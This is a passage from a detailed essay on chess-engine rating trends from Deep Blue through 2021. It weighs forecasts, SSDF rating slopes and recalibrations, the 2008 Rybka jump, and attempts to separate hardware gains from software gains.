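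The machine that won the rematch in 1997 allows a rough test of that condition. Hsu reports in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that it had 480 chess chips and searched about 200 million positions per second. That is a fifth of the planned speed but 267 times Deep Thought's, or eight doublings. The rule of 200 points per ply predicts a gain of 620 points and a rating of about 3220.

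Deep Blue won the match by 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a lead of 58 points. On the scale of the 1990 article, where Kasparov's record rating was about 2900, Deep Blue would be at about 2960, or 360 points above Deep Thought. That works out to 45 points per doubling instead of 77. But the result of six games, three of them draws, is consistent with a true strength anywhere from 140 points below Kasparov's to 310 above, so the gain per doubling could have been anywhere from 20 to 76 points.

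Even that range overstates the effect of speed, because the new chips also evaluated positions much more thoroughly. Hsu's team had set out to include every evaluation term it could find in chess books and to fix every known weakness of chess computers. Hsu explained that Deep Thought had been good enough for grandmaster tournaments but not for grandmaster matches, in which a human has time to learn from the machine's mistakes and exploit them. Estimates of the gain from doubling speed later fell further. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives 50 points as the usual estimate ten years earlier.

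### The forecasts against 1997

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would be world champion by the end of the decade. In a 1993 column, which Kurzweil (2024) reprinted as *The virtual book revisited*, he started from ratings of 2400 for the computer Hitech and 2800 for the human champion. A blog post, *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), reports that he assumed a gain of 45 points a year and predicted the date as 1998. At that rate, a computer starting in 1990 would close the 400-point gap in 8.9 years, at the end of 1998.

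The resulting year depends on the starting machine. Hitech reached 2400 in 1988, and counting from that year gives 1997. Deep Thought had 2552 by 1990, and counting from there gives 1995 or 1996. Kurzweil later described a different method in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). He said that he had worked out how many moves ahead a champion-level program would need to look and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough, and that his answer of 1998 was one year too late.

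Others expected a computer champion sooner. In February 1990 Compute!'s *Deep Thought* reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years. Coles got 1997 from his two lines, but then argued that 1994 was more realistic because Deep Blue's 1,000 processors would raise its rating to 3400. A few paragraphs earlier, he had written that an extra ply seemed to add only about 100 points above master level. By that figure, going from Deep Thought II's 5 million positions per second to a billion would add about 300 points, for a rating of 2850. Coles didn't do this calculation, but its result is close to the rating Deep Blue eventually reached.

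| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 2000, later given as 1998 | right, or 1 year late |
| Coles, from the two lines | 1994 | 1997 | exact |
| Coles, from Deep Blue's planned speed | 1994 | 1994 | 3 years early |

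Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had no rating trend to extend when he made his forecast in 1957. Among later forecasts, those that extended past ratings did better than those based on a planned machine. Past ratings already reflect the usual delays and smaller rating gains than the extra speed was expected to bring, which plans for a new machine leave out.

Berliner's group came to the opposite conclusion from Hsu's. After extensive self-play tests, it wrote in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship play in the foreseeable future. Regan places Deep Blue between the two projections. Deep Blue doesn't refute Berliner's conclusion, because its builders added knowledge as well as speed. Thompson's rough estimate that a champion would need 12 or 13 plies looks better than either projection. Tan told Horgan that the 1996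 machine examined every line to 12 plies and some lines further.

The line predicted 1997 exactly partly by luck. Either of two nearly equal players can win a six-game match, and Kasparov won his first against Deep Blue. Regan's ratings, based on move quality, put Deep Blue ahead both times, at 2915 to 2610 in the match it lost and 2850 to 2585 in the match it won. Each rating has a margin of error of around 200 points or more. The date also depended on IBM, which decided how much to spend and when to play. Coles's line tracked the best machine anyone had built, so it could reach the champion only if someone kept paying for special machines.

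### Above the home computers, below Moravec's line

Programs on home computers were still well below the champion's level in 1997. If the Swedish ratings rose after Genius 3.0 at their later average of just under 50 points a year, the best home program was rated about 2550 when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue was at a little over 2800, so the gap was about 250 points, or 350 after applying the 100-point cut SSDF made in 2000. At that rate, the gap amounted to five to seven years of progress. The first rating on the list above Kasparov's record of 2851 came in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, according to AI Impacts.

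Deep Blue was ahead because IBM built special chess chips instead of waiting for ordinary processors to improve. Hsu estimated that each chip did the work of 25 to 100 billion ordinary computer instructions per second, and the machine used 480 of them at once. Coordinating so many chips limited the system to about a fifth of its potential peak speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that this was equivalent to a general-purpose computer performing 3 trillion instructions per second.

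Deep Blue's lead over home computers was much larger in speed than in rating. Coles reported that most of the best programs on standard machines searched 5,000 to 10,000 positions per second. If that speed doubled every 18 months, it reached 30,000 to 60,000 by 1997, and Deep Blue was 3,000 to 6,000 times as fast. Kurzweil put the ratio at 25,600, in extracts that Tueschen (2003) posted under the title *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess*, but he multiplied the number of chips by their speed without allowing for the speed lost when chips work together. Even a ratio of 3,000 is almost 12 doublings. At 77 rating points per doubling, Deep Blue should have been about 900 points ahead of the home computers, but its lead was perhaps a third of that.

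Part of the difference may come from diminishing returns at high speed. Part of it comes from better commercial software. The builders of Deep Thought admitted in 1990 that the top commercial machines still judged positions better than theirs did. In 2002 the commercial program Deep Fritz, searching about 2.5 million positions per second, little more than 1% of Deep Blue's speed, drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The match had only eight games, which leaves a wide margin of error in estimating strength, but Kurzweil took it as evidence that Deep Fritz played at about Deep Blue's level because it was better at choosing which lines to search. Tueschen replied that a commercial show match was meaningless as a measure of strength.

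Deep Blue was weaker than the trend in earlier special-purpose machines would suggest. Regan points out that Moravec's chart is notably straight as far as Deep Thought II, which it puts near 2700 in the early 1990s, but that Deep Blue falls well below the line, at 2700 to 2750. On a graph of home computers, the same machine is above the trend. Muehlhauser's series switches from record machines to home computers just after 1997, so it drops Deep Blue, which was years ahead of the home computers that replace it.

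## 1997 to 2013: whether the line bends at the human champion

Deep Blue was an expensive special-purpose machine, and chess programs on home computers took several more years to reach the champion's level. The line for home computer ratings therefore passes the best human after 1997, so anyone testing for a bend has to specify whether they mean Deep Blue's win or the later crossing by home computers.

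### Dating the crossing

Computers are usually said to have overtaken the human champion in the 1997 match, but the match is weak evidence about ratings because, as AI Impacts points out, Deep Blue could win it without being the stronger player overall. AI Impacts instead uses the first year in which the best rating on the Swedish list was above the best human rating. That was 2006, when Rybka 1.2 passed Kasparov's record of 2851. Rybka's rating was also above the 2882 that Carlsen reached eight years later.

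Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, dates the crossing of the human level to 2005, with the program Shredder 9 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon. Shredder 9 is rated 2808 in Wikipedia's table of SSDF's year-end leaders, which Grace and AI Impacts both used. That is 43 points below Kasparov's record, so the date fits only if the human level is set lower than his record.

Both dates also depend on the 100 points that SSDF took off its ratings in 2000. If those points were restored, Deep Fritz 7, the leader at the end of 2002, would have a rating of 2859, above Kasparov's record. The crossing would then come four years earlier, twice the shift expected from the average slope, because the top rating rose only from 2791 in 2003 to 2808 in 2005.

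Matches between champions and programs on ordinary computers give a similar date. After several drawn matches, Fritz became the first commercial program to beat a reigning world champion in a formal match when it defeated Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

| Criterion | Year |
|---|---|
| A special machine beats the champion in a match | 1997 |
| Top SSDF rating above 2851, without the cut of 2000 | 2002 |
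| Hippke's date for home computers | 2005 |
| Top SSDF rating above 2851, as published | 2006 |
| A commercial program beats the champion in a match | 2006 |

By autumn 2008 the choice of criterion no longer mattered. FIDE's *1st October Ratings Published, Applicable in Dresden Olympiad* (2008) lists Veselin Topalov as the top human at 2791, while Deep Rybka 3 led the SSDF list at 3238. Even if SSDF ratings were still 200 points too high, the program's expected score against Topalov would have been about 81%.

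### Why the line might bend

A bend could take several forms. If progress had slowed from 50 points a year to 25, the best program would have been 250 points below the old line after ten years. In a plateau, ratings would stop rising for a few years and then might return to the old slope. A jump, which might follow the discovery of a much better method, would raise the line without changing its slope.

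Progress could be expected to slow somewhat at the champion's level. Beating Kasparov was the goal that attracted money and publicity, so sponsors had less reason to pay for a better machine once one had beaten him. Programmers had also taken much of their chess knowledge from books and strong players. A grandmaster can easily explain what is wrong with a weak program's moves, but is less able to help improve a program that beats him.

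But a search program does not need a human opponent to improve. A deeper search finds mistakes in another program's play as well as in a grandmaster's, and programmers can test a new version against the old one. The companies that sold chess software still had competitors to beat.

The statistician Jeff Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, thought something like a plateau had already arrived and doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the top humans. In an instalment on ChessBase, he pointed to seven consecutive drawn matches between top humans and top computers over five years. Programs were obviously improving, he wrote, so the best humans seemed to be improving at about the same rate.

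Drawn matches are not strong evidence of this. Suppose each match had six games and half the games were draws. Seven drawn matches would then show only that the average difference in strength was probably less than about 75 points. If programs gained 50 points a year, those that started 125 points behind would have been 125 points ahead five years later, and the expected score in the last match would have been about 4–2. But a 3–3 result is quite likely even then, so the programs could have improved steadily through a run of drawn matches.

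Sonas may still have been partly right about the humans. AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players can learn from them. If humans improve along with programs, the programs' results against humans can level off while their ratings against each other keep rising. The Swedish ratings can show only whether the programs' improvement slowed.

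### The slope before and after

Grace put the rise of the year-end leaders at 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Splitting that period at the match with Deep Blue shows whether the rate changed. The slopes below come from fitting a straight line by least squares to the year-end ratings in Wikipedia's table:

| Years | Points a year |
|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 49 |
| 1997–2007 | 50 |
| 1985–2007 | 52 |
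| 1985–2005 | 53 |
| 2006–2013 | 44 |
| 1997–2013 | 55 |
| 2008–2013 | −1 |

Ratings rose at practically the same rate in the 12 years before Deep Blue's victory and the ten years after it. The slope for the whole period is a little higher than for either half because the second line starts about 40 points above the end of the first. Adding the Super Constellation's 1631 from 1984 raises the first slope to 53, but the two rates are still similar.

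The yearly ratings scatter by 30 to 40 points around these lines, so the difference between the two slopes has a margin of error of about 9 points a year. The true margin is probably larger, because neighbouring years often share a program or a computer, so their ratings are not independent. The figures therefore rule out a halving of the rate after 1997, but not a slowdown from 50 points a year to 42.

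The year of the split matters more if one uses only the end points. From 1985 to 1999 the leader's rating rose 55 points a year, and from 1999 to 2007 it rose 43. SSDF had begun testing on a faster processor, a 450 MHz K6-2, in September 1999, according to ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists* (2002), so a split at the end of that year gives the whole benefit of the new machine to the earlier period. This may explain some of the apparent slowdown soon after Deep Blue.

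The comparison is much less informative for the later crossing, in 2006. The slope is 53 points a year up to 2005 and 44 from 2006 to 2013. But the second period has only eight ratings, and 303 of the 339 points that the leading rating gained between the end of 2006 and the end of 2013 came in 2008. The margin of error on the second slope is therefore almost 40 points a year.

There are two ways to leave out 2008. If the comparison stops at the end of 2007, the slope after Deep Blue is 50 and there is no bend. If the later years stay in but the 303-point step is subtracted from them, the slope from 1997 to 2013 drops from 55 to 31. The second method is too severe, because it removes a normal year's progress along with the jump. It also removes the effect of one change of computers while keeping the effects of earlier ones. Still, the two results show that the answer for the years after 2007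 depends heavily on the source of those 303 points.

### The cut of 2000

SSDF changed its scale close to the first crossing. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page dates the 100-point cut to the August 2000 list. The cuts between 1985 and 1989 total about another 180 points.

In December 1999, before the cut, the program Chess Tiger led the Swedish list with 2696. Graham Laight (1999) asked in a forum thread, *Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?*, whether this could be correct when only 11 human players had a higher FIDE rating. Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Crafty, answered that the two kinds of rating had nothing to do with each other, and that monkeys that played only other monkeys could easily have ratings above 2800.

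Laight defended SSDF by quoting its account of how it had set the list's level using games against humans. By then SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 50 points higher than Swedish ones, down from its 1995 estimate of 150. It also found its ratings fairly consistent with the results of the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where humans played computers. SSDF lowered all the ratings on the list eight months later.

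Wikipedia's table now lists Chess Tiger at 2594 for 1999, 102 points below the rating SSDF published at the time. The table evidently uses ratings from after the 2000 cut for the earlier years too, so the cut doesn't affect the slopes above. In the lists as SSDF originally published them, ratings are about 100 points higher for 1997, 1998 and 1999, but not for later years. Using those lists would reduce the slope from 1997 to 2007 from 50 points a year to 39, creating a convincing but false bend just after the match with Kasparov.

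Mixing the two scales also distorts the first decade. The Super Constellation's rating of 1631 is in the same table, so it is probably on the lowered scale, but Genius 3.0's rating of 2440 in early 1995 is from before the cut. On the lowered scale, Genius 3.0 would be at about 2340, and the rise over the first decade would be about 70 points a year instead of 80.

### Seven years on one computer

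The line is surprisingly straight up to 2007, because SSDF did not upgrade its computers at a steady pace. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists only six levels of hardware from the 90 MHz Pentium to the eight-core AMD. The leading programs moved from the K6-2 to the Athlon within about two years, then stayed on the Athlon until 2008.

SSDF tested the program Hiarcs 8 on both the K6-2 and the Athlon, and it rated 80 points higher on the Athlon. According to ChessBase's *shredder tops the ratings lists*, SSDF allowed 72 points for the difference when it compared programs across the two machines. The clock speed rose by a factor of 2.7, or 1.4 doublings, so each doubling added between 50 and 57 points.

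On the Athlon, the leading rating rose from 2709 at the end of 2001 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or 38 points a year. Faster hardware could not have contributed to this gain. Many programs had improved a little more slowly on the K6-2. SSDF reported in 2002 that several had gained 50 to 100 points on it in almost three years, or 17 to 35 a year. The leading rating rose unevenly on the Athlon, by 99 points in the four years from 2001 to 2005 and then by 127 in the next two, after Rybka appeared.

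SSDF kept the same computers for so long that several years of gains from faster processors appeared in its ratings at once in 2008. If it had upgraded every year, its ratings would have risen more steeply before 2008 and jumped less that year.

### The 2008 jump

On 26 September 2008 SSDF published a list with Deep Rybka 3 in first place at 3238. The previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1, had ended 2007 at 2935.

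SSDF tested the new program on the old Athlon as well as on the new Q6600, which makes it possible to separate the two causes of the jump. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008) gives the results:

| Program | Computer | Rating | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon 1.2 GHz | 2925 | |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Athlon 1.2 GHz | 3066 | +141 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600 2.4 GHz | 3227 | +161 |

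By this measure the new program contributed 141 points and the new computer 161. This split is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon, and its rating there had a margin of error of about 50 points either way. If its true rating was 3016, the program contributed 91 points and the computer 211; if it was 3116, the program contributed 191 and the computer 111.

Other lists provide a check on the software part. CCRL's top rating also jumped in 2008, although its reference machine stayed the same. *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* lists Rybka 3 at 3158 on a single processor and an earlier version, Rybka 2.2n2, at 2996. The 162-point difference is close to SSDF's 141 and has a smaller margin of error. The Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), another volunteer list, also showed a jump at about that time without new hardware.

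When a reader asked about the jump, Hippke suggested that it was an artefact of the Swedish list and that similar lists did not have it. The results from CCRL contradict this. Hippke's explanation does fit about half of the jump, the part that came from the change of computers.

The new computer raised the ratings of other programs too. SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, reported an average gain of 120 points, and Grace noted that this was roughly how much larger the jump was on the Swedish list than on the others. Some leading programs gained more. Fritz 11 rose by 166 points between the Athlon and the Q6600, Shredder 11 by 130 and Junior 10.1 by 124.

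Grace tried to divide the 120 points among the features of the new machine, which had twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. CCRL's comparisons of Rybka versions suggested about 30 points for the 64-bit system and 30 to 60 for each doubling of processors. Going from one core to four is two doublings, so the cores account for 60 to 120 points. This leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed.

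That is a surprisingly small gain from speed, given SSDF's own estimate of 70 points per doubling. Grace quotes the usual figures from chess forums, which were 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for each doubling of the number of processors. Adding 30 for the 64-bit system gives a predicted gain of 170, which is too high for the average program but close to the gains of Rybka and Fritz. The average probably includes programs that could not use four cores well, so the figure of 120 points is a better measure of the hardware's effect on the list than of its value to a program written to use it.

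### Five flat years

After the jump, the top rating on the Swedish list stopped rising. Deep Rybka 3 led with 3238 at the end of 2008, and Komodo 5.1 led with 3241 at the end of 2013. In between, the leading rating fell about as often as it rose.

Grace observed that a falling top rating makes little sense as a record of the best available play. Older programs remain available, so the best program available in 2011 cannot be weaker than the best in 2008. The drop must come from the ratings themselves, because additional games change the estimate for every program on the list. The leaders' ratings have error margins of about 30 points, so drops of 5 or 10 points are not meaningful.

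The other lists had their own problems in these years. The ratings of all the top programs on CEGT's list fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012, which suggests a change of method. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that the late jumps on CCRL's list most likely came from experiments with how the group calculated ratings. The earlier CCRL record is easier to interpret. The top program or version changed many times, but only two changes, in 2006 and 2008, produced large jumps, and both were to new versions of Rybka.

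Grace concluded that progress had been smooth since the 1960s except in the last five years. She also used the flat ratings to question a popular claim that open-source engines had caused a burst of progress. Robert Houdart credited the open-source engines Stockfish and IPPOLIT for much of the strength of his program Houdini, which was then at the top. But Grace found no general speedup in the ratings that sharing could explain, whenever its benefits were supposed to have arrived.

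While the top rating stayed flat, the programs below it kept improving. In ChessBase's list from just after the jump, Deep Fritz 11 was second with 3085, 142 points behind Deep Rybka 3. In Karlsson (2010), *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09*, Naum 4.2 was second with 3168 on the same type of computer. Second place had risen by 83 points in about two years, or roughly 40 a year. Hiarcs 13.1 had gained 88 points on the version before it, and the new Fritz had gained 27 on the Athlon and 37 on the Q6600. The programs behind the leader were improving at about the rate of the Athlon years and closing the gap.

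Over the whole period, software progress was also close to that rate. Using CCRL's list, Grace found that the top engine of 2013, a version of Komodo, was 256 points better than Rybka 1.1, the best program of early 2006, on the same number of processors. That averages about 37 points a year over seven years, almost the same as the 38 on SSDF's Athlon, although most of the gain came in one step.

The flat period also ended close to the old trend line. The line fitted to the leaders from 1985 to 2007 reaches 3274 when extended to the end of 2013, and Komodo 5.1 was only 33 points below that. The jump had put the top rating more than four years ahead of the trend, and five years without progress brought it back. In July 2020 the leader, Stockfish 11, had 3558, which was about 50 points, or one year's progress, below the extended line. The flat period was therefore temporary. It also began in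 2008, two years after the later crossing and 11 years after the earlier one, so the champion's level is an unlikely cause.

### AI Impacts' test for discontinuities

AI Impacts examined the Swedish list as part of a project on sudden technological progress. It measured each jump in years of progress by fitting a trend to the past ratings, then dividing the next rating's excess over that trend by the trend's yearly gain. It counted a jump of at least ten years as a large discontinuity. It found none between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump it considered worth noting was four years, in 2008.

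The calculation for 2008 is easy to reproduce. The line through the ratings from 1985 to 2007 rises 52 points a year and reaches about 3014 at the end of 2008. Deep Rybka 3 had 3238, which is 224 points higher, so

discontinuity = 224 / 52 = 4.3 years

A ten-year discontinuity would have required a rating 520 points above the line, enough to score 95% against a program on the line. Even Deep Blue, had SSDF tested it among the home computers of 1997, would probably have been only five to seven years ahead.

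About half the 2008 jump came from SSDF's late change of computers. On the Athlon alone, Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points above its predecessor. A normal year accounts for about 50 of those points, and the other 90 or so amount to less than two years of progress. Rybka 3 was an unusually good program, but most of the four-year discontinuity would have disappeared if the testers had bought new machines gradually.

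AI Impacts' discontinuity test can't detect a slowdown or a plateau. If the rate had fallen from 50 points a year to 25 in 1997, every later rating would have been below the old line, and the test would have found no discontinuity. Its result rules out a sudden leap as home computers passed the champion, but the evidence against a bend in 1997 comes from comparing the slopes before and after that year.

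### Games against humans and games between engines

Another long series has a more serious problem at the crossing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses ratings from 1957 to 2019. Up to 2006, the ratings come from games between computers and humans. From 2006, they come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other, because by then programs were stronger than any human. The source of the ratings therefore changes in the same year that SSDF's leader passed Kasparov's record.

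This kind of switch can change the slope as well as the level. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued three months before SSDF's cut that the club's ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the weakest ones, judging by results against humans. His explanation was that the programs all relied on the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and carefully prepared openings, so one that was slightly better at these could regularly beat the others. The same improvement would help less against a human with different strengths and weaknesses.

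Suppose Tomic was right and games between engines stretch rating differences, say, by a quarter. If programs gained a steady 40 points a year against humans, a series that switched from human games to engine games in 2006 would rise by 40 points a year before the switch and 50 after it, showing an acceleration that never happened. If progress against humans instead slowed from 50 points a year to 40 in 2006, the series would show a steady 50 and hide the slowdown. Nobody knows the true factor for 2006, when few strong players would still face a top program in a serious game.

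The SSDF's rating cut in 2000 did not change this, because it lowered all the ratings by the same amount. Three years later, Sonas (2003, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*) still questioned the high Swedish ratings.

For testing whether the line bends, however, the Swedish list has an advantage over a mixed series, because its ratings came throughout almost entirely from games between computers. ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) puts the total at 90,000 games by that year, and the several hundred games against humans are a tiny share of that. If games between computers stretch rating differences by a constant factor, both slopes grow by that factor and can still be compared. The comparison would fail only if the stretching changed around 1997, for instance because programs became more alike as programmers shared ideas. That is possible, but it would have to cancel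 a real change in progress almost exactly to produce slopes of 49 and 50.

### The end of expensive machines

Spending on hardware did change direction when computers reached the champion's level. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the cost of the computers behind the programs in their series rose until Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. They concluded that the desire for cheaper systems prevailed after Kasparov's defeat. Computing power kept growing over the long run because processor prices fell faster than budgets.

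The fall in spending also weakens part of Thompson and colleagues' argument. Part of their evidence that computing power causes better results is that people kept paying for more of it. They note that for chess after 1997, lower costs may have left users with less reason to check whether additional computing was worth the money.

The fall in what sponsors would pay for a supercomputer had little effect on SSDF's ratings, because its members had always used ordinary computers, such as a home PC with an Athlon processor. The companies that wrote the programs had never depended on such sponsors either.

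Moravec and Coles's line for the best machine anyone had built reached a little over 2800 with Deep Blue in 1997. Home programs had about the same rating on the Swedish list in 2004 and 2005. If the two scales are comparable, the best computer play made little or no progress for seven or eight years. Without the cut made in 2000, home programs would have reached that level in 2001, which shortens the pause to about four years. Deep Fritz's draw with Kramnik in 2002 fits the shorter estimate somewhat better. Under either estimate, the record machines did plateau at the level of the human champion. The fact that people no longer had a reason to pay for such machines explains this better than any limit on how well a computer could play.

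## 2013 to 2021: separating faster computers from better programs

Rating lists with fixed hardware give the simplest measure of software progress. On CCRL's list, Grace found Rybka 4.1 at 3102 and Rybka 1.1 at 2892 on equivalent hardware. She reports the difference as 204 points, but the two ratings are 210 apart.

If computing power doubles every two years, CCRL's gain of 30 to 60 points per doubling of processors amounts to 15 to 30 points a year, or 30% to 60% of the long-run rise of 50 points a year. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half of all progress, though she called the estimates very noisy. Two processors do less useful work than one processor at twice the speed, so the range may be too low. Nearly all of the software gain came in the 2008 jump, so it may not be typical of other years. Other methods give very different answers. For example, Thompson and colleagues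 later attributed 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power.

### Crafty in 1995 and 2010

Robert Hyatt had already tried to measure the contributions of hardware and software with his own program, Crafty. In 2010, posting as bob in *Final results*, he compared the 1995 version with the newest one on the same computer and against the same opponents. Each version played 60,000 games, and the newest was 360 points stronger.

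Hyatt then gave the 1995 version half its normal thinking time, and later a quarter, while its opponents kept theirs. The first halving lowered its rating by 76 points and the second by another 88, so he estimated that each doubling of speed was worth about 80 points. The old version had searched 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Hyatt put its speed on a six-core processor of 2010 at 30 million. Six cores sharing one search duplicate some of each other's work, so he counted the new machine as about 1,000 times as fast, which is ten doublings. That made the gain from hardware 800 points, roughly twice the 360 from software. Hyatt did not particularly trust either figure, but he thought the ratio would hold. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, had expected clever programming to matter more, but concluded from Hyatt's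 test that he was probably wrong, at least for Crafty.

Don Dailey, one of the programmers of Komodo, used early results from the same test to argue the opposite in a thread titled *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*. Crafty had competed with the best programs in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 Rybka 4 was about 300 points stronger. Dailey added those 300 points to the 377 that Crafty had gained in the early results, for a total of 677. At 60 points per doubling of speed, computers would have to become about 2,500 times as fast to add 677 points, and Hyatt's estimate of the actual speedup at that stage was 1,500 times.

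They also disagreed about which old computer to use. Dailey thought a 90 MHz Pentium was too weak to represent 1995, when more powerful machines were on sale. Hyatt answered that almost everyone in computer chess had used Intel PCs. He added that if rare and expensive machines counted, one could pick a 1995 supercomputer and find no hardware progress at all.

The two men's figures, 800 points from hardware and 677 from software, can't both be right as parts of one total. They add up to almost 1,500 points in 15 years, but the top Swedish rating rose by only about 900 between early 1995 and the end of 2008, and then stopped rising. Some of the difference is because SSDF's computers were slower than Hyatt's six-core machine. But the gain per doubling also depends on the program and on how fast it already runs, so multiplying one measured value by ten is risky. Hyatt's own two halvings of speed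 gave results that differed by 12 points.

### Christiano's three factors

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, wanted to know how easily research improves algorithms, and chess has an unusually long and consistent record. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided the progress of engines into three factors:

- better software
- bigger computers
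- software that is better adapted to bigger computers

Adaptation to newer hardware is the hardest part to measure. A modern engine stores its evaluations in a very large table in memory and divides its search among many processor cores. These methods help a lot on a modern computer but hardly at all on one with a single core and a few megabytes of memory. Their benefit therefore shows up as software progress only when engines are compared on modern hardware.

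Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the old-hardware match, the old engine runs on a typical computer of its time, and the testers reduce the new engine's computing power until the two play equally well. This measures how much software has improved at the task the old engine was written for. In the new-hardware match, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the testers increase the old engine's computing power until it plays as well as the new one. This result also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern hardware. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. Software would then be 100 times as efficient by the first measure and 10,000 times by the second, and adaptation would explain the remaining factor of 100.

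He suggested testing Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, against a recent Stockfish, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He asked testers to give both engines only as much memory as the old computer had when running them on old hardware. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned knowledge that took more computing to produce than anyone could have afforded when the old computer was current.

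Michael Hippke, who had already run part of the experiment, guessed in reply that software explained about 70% of the gains. In its developers' own tests, Stockfish had gained about 700 points in about eight years on constant hardware, and Hippke expected faster computers to have added about 375.

### Slowing Stockfish down

Hippke took one modern engine and reduced its computing step by step. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the fullest account. Stockfish 8 had a CCRL rating of 3302 with 15 minutes for 40 moves on an old Athlon, or 22.5 seconds per move. At 777,000 nodes per second, it could search 17.5 million nodes in that time. Hippke's own computer was about ten times as fast, so it could search as many in 2.24 seconds. He played Stockfish with that allowance against Stockfish with half of it, then halved both allowances and repeated the match, continuing through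 12 halvings.

Hippke compared the results with an earlier series by Kai Laskos, reported in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. In 2013, Laskos matched the engine Houdini 3 against a copy of itself that was given twice as many nodes. Laskos ran 5,000 games at each of the six lowest levels and 1,000 to 2,000 at each of the others. The table shows the gain from each doubling and Stockfish's rating after it. Stockfish's node counts are about 7% higher than those shown.

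| Nodes per move | Houdini 3 gain | Stockfish 8 gain | Stockfish 8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | | 1903 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 335 | 2238 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 201 | 2439 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 277 | 2716 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 86 | 2802 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 175 | 2977 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 53 | 3030 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 67 | 3097 |
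| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 108 | 3205 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 35 | 3240 |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 28 | 3268 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 20 | 3288 |
| 8 to 16 million | | 14 | 3302 |

Stockfish gained 863 rating points over ten doublings, from 17,000 to 17.5 million nodes. The average gain of 86 points per doubling is close to the usual rules of thumb, but hardly any of the doublings were near it. The first three each added more than 200 points, and the last added 14.

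Stockfish's figures vary widely. Hippke played only 100 games for the match at the top, so its result could be off by 30 points or more. He played 1,000 games per match in the lower half, but the figures there still varied widely. Some of the variation may come from the program itself. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Adam Hair reported that Houdini 2 gained 173 points from its eighth ply but 235 from its ninth, and Houdini's programmer confirmed that the search changes at a depth of nine plies. Stockfish's four highest doublings averaged only 24 points, well below the 70 that forum members usually assumed.

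Houdini's curve is much smoother and flattens more slowly. When a reader asked whether Stockfish was just better optimised for small amounts of computing, Hippke pointed out that developers test most changes in very fast games, because each change needs thousands of games. They therefore have a reason to tune an engine for a few million nodes per move, but nobody tunes it for a few thousand.

A third engine shows a similar curve over much longer thinking times. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester who posts as fastgm played Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time, for 3,000 games per match. The eight doublings raised the thinking time from about a fifth of a second per move to 50 seconds, and added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The longest match used more than 5,700 hours of thinking time, which helps explain why few people run such tests at tournament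 speed.

Komodo's gains from doubled thinking time flattened because each extra ply of search added less strength. In the fastest match the side with more time searched 17.4 plies against 15.4, and in the slowest 29.9 against 28.0. Doubling the time added about two plies in both cases, so the growth of the search tree did not cause the flattening. But each extra ply was worth about 73 rating points in the fast match and only 27 in the slow one.

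Results against other opponents suggest that the curve is real, although all three series are self-play tests, which tend to exaggerate differences. In the same forum thread as Hair, Laskos played Komodo 5 at various speeds against Houdini 3 at a fixed speed, and found gains of 107, 93 and 81 points for successive doublings from half a second to four seconds per move. Komodo's co-developer Larry Kaufman compared the program's 64-bit and 32-bit versions on ordinary rating lists. The two were identical, except that the 64-bit version ran almost exactly twice as fast. It led by about 90 points on blitz lists and by 71 on CCRL's list with ten times as much thinking time.

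How far the curve rises is much less certain. Laskos fitted a formula to the Houdini results and calculated that an engine with unlimited time would reach about 4870 on CCRL's scale. He also offered a simpler rule, in which a doubling from N nodes per move adds

18,100 / (ln N)²

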